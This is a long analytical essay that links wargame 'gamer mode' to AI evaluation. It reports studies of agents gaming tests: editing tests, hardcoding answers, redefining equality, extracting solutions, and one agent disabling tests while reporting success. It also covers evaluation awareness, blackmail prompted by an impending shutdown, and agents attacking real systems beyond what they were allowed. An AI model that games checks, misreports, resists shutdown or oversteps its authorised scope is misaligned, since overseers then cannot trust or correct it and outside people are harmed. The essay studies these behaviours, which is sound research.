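*EvilGenie* (2025), another test of coding agents, uses a method similar to changing the clock. Its designers remove a random 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and don't tell the agent they exist. A program that solves the problem should pass these hidden cases too, while one that only stores the answers to the visible cases will probably fail them.

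### Victory points and Swedish cadets

Anders Frank, who studied wargames in Swedish military education, calls the attitude behind such play "gamer mode". In his doctoral thesis, *Gamer Mode*, Frank (2015) starts by observing that a game is both a set of rules and a fiction. Players can focus on either, and military teachers have a problem when a student focuses only on the rules and does whatever it takes to win.

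In a 2012 study, Frank described players who stop treating their units as what they represent. For instance, a player might treat a supply company as a piece that can block a road for one turn, and no longer consider what would happen to its soldiers or how the army would eat afterwards.

Frank also tested whether visible victory points could be a cause. In an experiment, 81 Swedish cadets fought the same battle with the same orders, but only some could see victory points. Frank compared the condition of their units at the end of each of three rounds. If points encourage cadets to treat units as expendable, cadets who see them should end up with units in worse condition.

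Support units ended all three rounds in worse condition when cadets could see the points. In the third round, their average condition was 1.05 with points and 1.34 without. This matters because commanders normally try to keep such units out of direct combat. Across all units, the difference was statistically significant only in the third round.

The effective sample is smaller than the number of units, because units in the same match share the same commanders and luck. There were only five to ten matches per condition, so a couple of reckless players could noticeably change an average.

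Frank's measure is also indirect, because it records damage to units rather than the cadets' reasons for risking them. Damage depends partly on how hard the opponent attacks, and a cadet might lose a support unit while sincerely trying to carry out the orders. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that visible points make players more careless with their forces. It does not show how much either group's play differed from how experienced officers would fight.

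Implausible results, like points, can put players into gamer mode. In *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming* (2011), Frank studied cadets who played a commercial wargame in a war science course. The computer sometimes produced battle results that the cadets found implausible. This could make them stop believing that the game portrayed war accurately, which gave them less reason to play it as a war. But it could also make them curious about why the result had occurred. Frank argues that a teacher can still use such results to teach.

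### How often agents game their tests

AI developers have much more data on gamesmanship than Frank could collect. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried out its software and research tasks on people and agents to make the tasks clear and hard to cheat on. But METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that recent models still tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code.

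Cheating can greatly distort a measurement. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software.

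| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, though it seems fairer. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

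Other experiments are designed to provoke the behaviour so that researchers can count it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated.

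GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered tasks in a set drawn from real multi-file software projects, but only 2.9 per cent in a similar set of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or changed the meaning of "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted ways to cheat in 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Depending on the game, an agent could open a hidden file with the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, or read or alter its opponent's instructions. Twelve models used them in an average of 17.2 per cent of runs, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

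These averages hide large differences between temptations. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10 per cent. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution, but it exploited the bug in 28 per cent of runs. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour with one temptation does not predict its behaviour with another.

Whether an agent games its score depends as much on the task as on the model. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents could improve their scores by questionable means on several tasks. None did so on a set of competition mathematics problems, but on another benchmark the checks flagged most runs. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 averaged 1.6 and 0.8 instances of this behaviour per run, nearly always by finding out which test items they had failed and writing training examples to cover them. Two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1, mostly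 by repeating the same method with different random starting points and keeping the best result, as some human researchers also do.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, therefore advises against pooling such figures into one rate of reward hacking. The figures of 76 per cent for impossible tasks and 17.2 per cent for games with planted temptations measure different things. Neither is an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary tests, which may offer fewer chances to do so. Still, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) cites an audit of five public benchmarks which found that agents could demonstrably cheat on more than 15 per cent of the tasks.

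### What instructions change

If agents cheat because nobody has clearly told them what is off limits, better instructions should stop them. Zhong and colleagues checked this with coding tasks in which two tests contradicted each other. In their strictest instructions, they told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, rather than shape its code to pass. They also tried giving models a way to end the task and ask for human help.

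| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3 | Short problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Large projects | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Large projects | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | GPT-5 | Large projects | 54% | 9% |
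| Option to ask for help | o3 | Large projects | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked models to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that cheated was arguably following one of two conflicting instructions. But when the researchers removed the request to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85 per cent of the short problems.

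The option to ask for help worked very well for the two OpenAI models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. This suggests that some of the cheating happened because the models had no acceptable way to fail. Wargame players can be in a similar position if the rules give them no way to decline a bad mission.

Other studies also found that instructions help but don't solve the problem. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, an AI judge found that o3 cheated in all ten runs of one task. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the number to three in ten. If that instruction had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in every model they tested this way, but never to zero.

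Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told models not to use the specific exploit each task offered. All of them then cheated less often except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated to begin with. They warn that instructions may be less effective in practice, because developers usually don't know every exploit in advance and so cannot specifically forbid each one.

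Pressure to win barely changed how often the models cheated. Roth and colleagues told some models just to win, promised others rewards and punishments, and told a third group that they would be replaced if they failed. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater pressure. If these models were like competitive cadets, one would expect higher stakes to make them cheat more.

### Habits from training and drift during a run

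Frank's cadets had the same orders whether or not they saw points, so the points seem to have changed their attitude during the exercise. An AI model may already have a habit of playing for points before the exercise starts. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program or another model scores the results. Behaviour that raises the score becomes more likely, including behaviour that exploits a fault in the scoring.

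Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this explanation. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They gave both versions of each model the same exploitable tasks, such as summarising articles when one of the article files was empty. The later version exploited the tasks more often in all four cases, with relative increases between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent on coding tasks, which had been a large part of the training, and 43 per cent on other tasks.

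Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading models' training records, so they could not tell whether the models had learned to cheat in training or had learned a general style of reasoning that leads to cheating.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports a similar trend in one model over the course of training. The model received a direct instruction and a hint that a different answer would earn more reward, and it followed the hint more often as training went on. It sometimes did so even after a warning that people would review its reasoning, and in some cases it decided that the warning was a bluff. The released version of OpenAI's o3 followed the hint less often, perhaps because of later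 safety training.

But training on scores does not always produce a general habit of cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems, with 26 types of exploit, that the group built to study how the habit develops. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the group expected. In separate experiments, cheating carried over to new coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 models.

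Agents can also start exploiting a game partway through a run, as cadets do. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. The models often played several games before first opening the hidden solution, but after that they almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive. A simpler explanation is that the models now knew where to find the answer. The NAVTAG officer presumably kept watching the clock for the same reason.

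Agents also seem more likely to cheat after they fail. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the games became harder. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit their work after a failed test, the average cheating rate rose from 33 to 38 per cent. Cadets who have spent years playing commercial games for points may also bring habits from those games to a wargame. There is therefore a difference of degree between people who start playing just to win during a wargame and models that were already inclined to cheat.

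Hiding the score may lead cadets to go back to thinking about their orders, but a model that learned to pursue a score in training may look for one that nobody has mentioned, or behave as if there were one. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the instructions never mention evaluation, but agents can come across parts of the scoring system while exploring their files and exploit them.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, and the agents also got worse at the original, honest tasks. The drop in cheating is weak evidence that hiding the score makes agents less inclined to cheat, because an agent that cannot see a faulty test has hardly any way to pass it. Frank's cadets, by contrast, could have sacrificed their support units just as easily without seeing any points.

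A closer copy of Frank's experiment would leave the loophole open for every agent and tell only half of them that they would be scored. If both halves cheated equally often, the announced score would not be the cause of the cheating.

Even then, researchers would want to know what the model was responding to. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist distinguishes trained reflexes from flexible pursuit of reward. A model with a reflex repeats a trick that was rewarded in training, even where it is useless, while a model that pursues reward works out what will score well and adapts. Hiding the score would not stop a reflex, and it would stop flexible pursuit only if the model could not guess how the test was scored.

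*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers a way to detect flexible pursuit. The researchers train copies of a model on invented documents that give different accounts of what a grader prefers, then give the copies the same task without mentioning those preferences. The more each copy's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, the more the model is seeking reward. When the researchers deliberately trained models to cheat, the models became much more sensitive to these beliefs. Some models therefore adapt to a grader that appears nowhere in the task, although this doesn't rule out reflexes in other cases.

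### When the real job also has a score

A developer might reply that reward hacking isn't a distortion. Companies use coding agents on projects with visible tests, and Zhong and colleagues gave agents access to the tests partly because this is common in real software work. If an agent would cheat the same way at work, the test has correctly predicted its behaviour.

Reports from ordinary use are mixed. In the discussion under nostalgebraist's post, one user describes leaving an agent to work until it passed a few hundred tests. The agent reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written fixed answers for ten others. Nostalgebraist, however, had not noticed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in routine use. The first user suggests that agents behave better when a person checks in often, which would explain both experiences. These are anecdotes, and people who check less often may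 also miss more cheating.

The reply is strongest when the loophole also exists in the real job. In one task by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service agent had to end every conversation with a link for rating its performance. The task tested whether the agent left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. Real companies use such ratings, so an agent that does this in the test could do the same on the job.

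The reply is much weaker when the loophole exists only in the test. An agent being tested might find the official fix in a project's future history, but in real work nobody would have written that fix yet. The test may still reveal a general tendency to take shortcuts, but this inference calls for caution because Roth and colleagues found that models that gave in to one temptation often resisted another.

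Whether cheating spoils a test also depends on what the sponsor wants to know. METR was mainly measuring what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and cheating made that almost impossible to estimate. The cheating would have been one of the most useful results for a company deciding whether to let the model work on its code unsupervised. But METR could count only the cheating it detected, and it warns that a later model caught cheating less often might have learned to hide it.

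## When nothing real is at stake

A wargame player who ignores the score and takes the role seriously still knows that a wrong decision won't kill anyone or end a career. Rubel believed that this makes players more aggressive than real commanders. His belief is hard to test because a designer can remove victory points from a game to see what changes, but cannot add real deaths.

### Story as a substitute for danger

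In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that players who live through a story in a good wargame can feel some of the strain of the real decision, even though no real people die. They call this a synthetic experience.

Perla and McGrady start with how people read novels. A reader believes a story for a moment before separating fact from fiction, and does this less carefully when there is no need to act on the story. Wargame players do have to act on it. The designers write the opening, but the players create the rest through what they decide and say, and they have to keep up their roles in front of other people. Perla and McGrady think this makes the fiction harder for players to dismiss than for readers.

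The experimental evidence for this is thin. Perla and McGrady cite a study in which students read either a plain account of how George Washington became president or one that built up suspense about the result. Those who read the suspenseful account took longer to confirm that Washington had been the first president, although they all knew it. Perla and McGrady say the study "doesn't prove much", and briefly doubting a familiar fact is very different from fearing that you will start a war.

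Players' own accounts are better evidence that games can produce strong feelings. The former senator Sam Nunn played the US president in Dark Winter, a 2001 game about a smallpox attack. He later told Congress about the "simulated shock, stress, and horror". Players in RAND's political games had also described a sense of responsibility.

But Dark Winter also shows a weakness of immersion. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. The players' distress was a reaction to an exaggerated threat. A vivid story can make players take a fictional crisis seriously, but how strongly they feel depends on how the designer wrote it, and nobody knows whether officials would feel the same in a real crisis. Perla and McGrady also note that players sometimes do things in a game that they would avoid at work, because "it's only a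 game".

Their main claim is that playing games changes people and prepares them for real crises. That could be true even if players make quite different decisions in the game than they later would in office.

Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, argues that players' decisions in a wargame are not a reliable guide to what they would do outside it, a problem that immersion may not solve. He cites research on intelligence failures which found that people cannot estimate how they would have behaved with different information, even if they are introspective and have good reason to get it right. Yet a wargame asks players to imagine themselves in another situation and make a decision there. He thinks the problem is worst for events no player has experienced, such as nuclear war.

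This objection is strongest against a player who stops to ask, "What would I do if this were real?" Perla and McGrady could reply that an absorbed player is making a decision rather than predicting one. That seems fair for a player who is arguing with colleagues about an urgent message. But unlike an official, even this player knows that the crisis is a game. Downes-Martin would rather use games to study how players interpret information and which options they reject.

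### Real and imaginary payoffs

Economists can test a small version of the problem by paying people for their choices. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury asked people to make ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one. In the version with the largest prizes, the safer lottery paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one paid $346.50 or $9. The chance of the higher prize rose with each choice. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have picked the safer lottery four times.

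In an experiment by Holt and Laury, people picked the safer lottery an average of 5.3 times when the money was imaginary and 7.2 times when it was real. With prizes less than a quarter as large, the gap was smaller, with averages of 4.9 and 6.0. Fewer than twenty people played for the largest prizes, and everyone answered the imaginary version first, which may have affected their later choices. Holt and Laury removed this order effect in 2005 and still found a gap.

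These results fit the idea that people take more risks when nothing depends on the outcome. But even the largest prize was a few hundred dollars, and the players could not lose their own money, so no trend in such data can be extended to a decision that might kill thousands of people. Taking risks is also different from being aggressive. A president who thinks backing down will invite a second attack may see restraint as the riskier choice, and a greater dislike of risk would then favour using force.

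Real stakes do not always make people more reluctant to cause harm. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told people that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock. Participants could press a button to send the shock to one other mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know that. Of these participants, 84 per cent pressed the button. In a separate group that only imagined the situation, 66 per cent said they would press it.

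Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments on financial incentives and found that payment most often had no effect on average performance. Experiments like these show that imaginary stakes can distort decisions, but the size and even the direction of the distortion depend on the task. They support Rubel's general worry better than his specific claim that players are too aggressive.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

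Human players know they are in a game, but an AI model has to work it out from clues, such as a question that reads like an exam or a company with suspiciously few employees, and it may reach different conclusions in different runs. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its written reasoning or examining its internal activity.

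In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had twelve models judge which were which. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether the record's likely purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

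Each model's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, which would put about one pair in nine in the wrong order. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested, the newest from each company did best, though all three companies have since released newer ones.

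These scores depend on how researchers collect the records and phrase the questions. Some models' work looked more like real use to every judge, and which model produced a record explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Questions chosen to suit one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the twelve models.

Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes the model answers honestly. Asking can also make a model suspect a test. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers asked models that had received criminal instructions whether they were in a test. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently said it was, and GPT-5.2 did so seven times out of ten. But the transcripts showed that models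 took the question as a sign of a test, so their answers could not show whether they had already suspected one.

Reading a model's reasoning avoids this problem but misses whatever the model leaves out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5 per cent of the time, and the later Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned unprompted that they were being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

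*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six smaller models wrote with what went on inside them. The researchers gave each model 1,000 questions from an honesty test and had GPT-5.4 score the written answers from 0, for no sign of awareness of being tested, to 3. At least 93.9 per cent of every model's answers scored 0.

However, a figure for stated awareness means little without the scoring instructions given to the judge model. Under the four-point guide, GPT-5.4 had to choose the lower score when in doubt, and it scored 3 to 6 per cent of answers from the fully trained Olmo models as showing some awareness. When Heidari and colleagues had the same kind of answers scored from 0 to 100, between 57 and 67 per cent scored above zero.

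To look inside the models, Heidari and colleagues built a *linear probe*. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the second prompt from its activity on the first. The average of these differences, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *v*. The probe then scores any new prompt *x* by how far the activity it produces, *a*(*x*), points in that direction:

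s(x) = a(x) · v

A high probe score means the model's internal activity resembles its activity when responding to a real user. The probe distinguished test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. But its scores barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

One possible reason is that the models recognise tests without saying so. Another is that the probe detects something else, since questions from an honesty test also differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject. Heidari and colleagues found some evidence that the direction concerns evaluation. When they artificially pushed the activity of three of the models towards the "evaluator" end, those models more often mentioned being tested.

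Donnelly and colleagues examined whether such methods can detect a model's awareness of being tested when the model never states it. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. On a standard set of exam questions, the symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers. This fell to 0.1 per cent when the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was not being evaluated. They then used three types of internal measurement to predict when the symbol would appear, without giving the methods any information about its meaning. The best version of each type reached a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and none worked reliably on all four.

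The failure is discouraging because this was meant to be an easy case. But the model mostly reacted to exam-like questions. On several safety tests, which resemble requests from malicious users, it added the symbol in fewer than one in ten answers. The study is therefore better evidence about detecting "this looks like an exam" than about detecting "someone is checking whether I behave well".

### Two opposite errors

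A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that researchers are testing its conduct, from simulation awareness, its recognition that its surroundings are fake. The first may hide misconduct, while the second may exaggerate it. A model can have either without the other. For example, an agent in a hacking exercise may correctly conclude that the computers are fake but still think that the exercise measures only its skill.

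The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named the systems the agent was allowed to attack, and the researchers counted how often it completed an attack on an outsider. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The later Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

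Anthropic's models appear to have improved greatly, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. In 2 per cent of its runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be being tested, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models may have become safer, or better at recognising this type of test.

GPT-6 Astra's result has the opposite problem, because the model might have held back on the real internet. In 89 per cent of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. An earlier report on the same model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), also suggested that simulation awareness might have caused some of its attacks. But when the researchers added a sentence saying that everything not listed was off limits, the number of runs with forbidden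 actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain many of the attacks, regardless of simulation awareness.

The two errors push in opposite directions, so they could also cancel out. If some runs are too good and others too bad, the average might be roughly right, and nobody could detect the errors from the average alone.

### What the blackmail experiment can show

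*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, found that an AI model behaved very differently depending on whether it said its situation was real or a test. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4, which newer models have long since replaced, control of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It resorted to blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test.

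The overall rate of blackmail depends on how often the model says each thing. If *t* is the share of runs that it takes for a test, then:

overall rate = 55 × (1 − t) + 6.5 × t

| Share of runs taken for a test | Overall rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 100% | 6.5% |

Suppose a developer tests an old model that classifies 20 per cent of its runs as tests, and a new one that classifies 80 per cent that way. If both models blackmail at the rates above, measured blackmail falls from 45 to 16 per cent. The developer might announce that misconduct has dropped by almost two thirds, although the new model is just as likely as the old one to blackmail someone when it classifies the situation as real. Järviniemi and colleagues faced this difficulty with Anthropic's newer models.

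The runs in which Claude Opus 4 said it was in a test may also have differed from the rest in other ways, because its conclusion was not assigned at random. The split therefore does not prove that the model held back because it recognised the test.

For an invented example, imagine that 100 runs contain careful reasoning and 100 contain hasty reasoning. Careful runs lead to blackmail 5 per cent of the time and hasty ones 58 per cent, whatever the model says about the situation. Careful reasoning also picks up more clues, so the model says "test" in 95 of the careful runs but only 3 of the hasty ones:

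| What the model said | Careful runs | Hasty runs | Expected cases of blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 95 | 3 | 6.5 | 6.6% |
| Real | 5 | 97 | 56.5 | 55% |

These rates are almost identical to Anthropic's, but in this example recognising the test has no effect on blackmail, so convincing the model that every situation was real would not change how often it resorted to blackmail. The developer in the earlier example would also be wrong to distrust the new model's lower score if more careful reasoning had produced it.

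To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to change only what the model thinks. Telling it that the situation is real may not be enough. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), researchers told models that a user was carrying out their criminal plans in the real world. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models almost never rated this claim as credible, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted one version of it in 94.5 per cent of runs.

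Such a claim can still affect behaviour. When the researchers combined it with a statement about the model's responsibility, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate rose from 4.5 to 73.2 per cent, even though the model rarely called the claim credible. A model may act cautiously on a possibility it considers unlikely, as people do when they treat every gun as loaded.

### Whether awareness changes what models do

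Studies that directly change a model's awareness of being tested have had different results, and Heidari and colleagues summarise several of them. Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' reasoning and found that thoughts about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such thoughts made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted and removed such thoughts in open-weight models and found little effect on their answers.

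The disagreement may come partly from what the models could guess about the test. *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a farming game in which agents can avoid killing animals if they accept some loss themselves. When researchers told a Claude Sonnet model only that the game was an evaluation, the share of animals it killed fell from 19 to 10 per cent. When they added that the score depended on animal deaths, the share fell below 1 per cent, and the same happened with the other model they tested.

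Without these hints, many models described the task as a game or simulation, but those that did were no more likely to spare animals. Knowing that a task is a test does not help a model look good if it does not know what the test measures. A model might reasonably think a farming game measures how efficiently it can farm.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, gives an even clearer example. In one dangerous task, a model suspected it was being evaluated and considered that the right answer might be to refuse. But its suspicion also gave it a reason to go ahead: it decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

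Averages can hide such cases. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of runs where its reasoning mentioned an evaluation and 39 per cent of runs where it did not. The gap does not establish that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, because, as with the blackmail figures, suspicion was not randomly assigned. *SayDo* concluded that awareness did not systematically influence the outcomes.

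If this explanation is right, awareness should matter most in tests whose purpose is obvious, such as a request for help with a crime or an email that offers a chance to blackmail someone, and less when the measured behaviour is a side effect of an ordinary task. The published studies cannot confirm this because they used different models and tests. A direct check would use one task and vary separately whether the model knows it is being tested and whether it knows what the test measures. *HarvestBench* comes close to this design, but only with two models.

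Editing a model's stated awareness of being tested may also be changing the wrong thing. Heidari and colleagues cite a study by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety tests without ever mentioning that they were being tested. Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning would not undo an effect like that, so a study that edits reasoning and finds no change has ruled out only one way awareness could affect behavior.

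### When models called real systems a simulation

In 2026, several AI agents left their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. Unlike simulations, these cases can show how a model behaves when the harm is real but the model's output describes it as not real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its models that they had no internet access, when a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise, and that this was arguably reasonable. On this view, the incidents were mainly operational failures, and the models might have behaved well if they had known the systems were real.

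In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The case that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1 per cent as real. It seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

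Investigators also replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. At one point in the run, this raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it took the forbidden action stayed at about 45 per cent. The model abandoned its original plan every time only when the investigators inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was live, and in 22 per cent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

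Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the exercise included it. The second, an internal research model, first concluded that it was inside a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. In most replays it carried on, so it may have stopped in the actual incident only by luck.

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 attacked real people whom it called "personas". They replayed the incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When the researchers paused to ask, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone real. But it continued the attack in every replay until they added a section headed "DO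 NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the model. The position of the information may explain the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues put the information in a summary of the model's earlier work, while Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model read. Anthropic also found that a reminder of which systems were off limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier.

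Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the institute's replays often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they answered that it would harm real people. Downes-Martin doubts that people can say how they would act under other conditions, and these models' answers to direct questions were similarly poor predictors of their behaviour during a task.

The belief that nothing was real cannot explain every incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In reasoning quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent called the company an "external service unrelated" to its task and the attack "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

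### What to do with a result from a suspicious model

Evaluators disagree about how to treat a model that keeps saying it is in a test. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model said this so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. The decision was defensible if the model had behaved well, since good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

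Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that its surroundings are fake. Some models also write this in real use, and Mythos 5 did so while attacking real people. A model that misbehaves whenever it labels a situation a simulation is dangerous if it also labels real situations that way.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Both newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their misconduct would predict real harm only if they also mistook real systems for simulated ones, and a fully simulated test cannot measure how often they would make that mistake.

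## How facilitators, umpires and sponsors shape the result

Even if players behave as officials would, the people who run the game can produce a misleading result. They decide what each move achieves and write the final report. They can also change how the players behave.

These two effects need different remedies. If an umpire wrongly rules that a ship has survived a missile attack, an analyst with a full record can correct the ruling afterwards, although later moves will already have depended on it. But no analyst can work out from the record what a captain who played timidly because an admiral was watching would have done otherwise, so someone would have to run the game again without the admiral.

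### Umpires as players

Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that adjudicators are the dominant players in a wargame, although game designers wrongly treat them as impartial controllers. He thinks the usual methods fail on new problems, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, where experience and data are scarce. An umpire can look up the likely result of a tank battle in a table, but no table shows whether a cyber attack would make a government back down. The umpire has to judge that from personal beliefs, which then become part of the result. Goldblum and Reddie worry that, in the worst case, a control cell could steer a game towards an outcome that justifies a sponsor's programme.

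Even a small bias can matter if it affects every turn. In an invented example, a convoy must survive five attacks, and a fair umpire would give it an 80 per cent chance each time. It would then survive all five about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). An umpire who slightly overrates escort ships might give it a 90 per cent chance each time. No single ruling would look unreasonable, but the convoy would survive all five attacks about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

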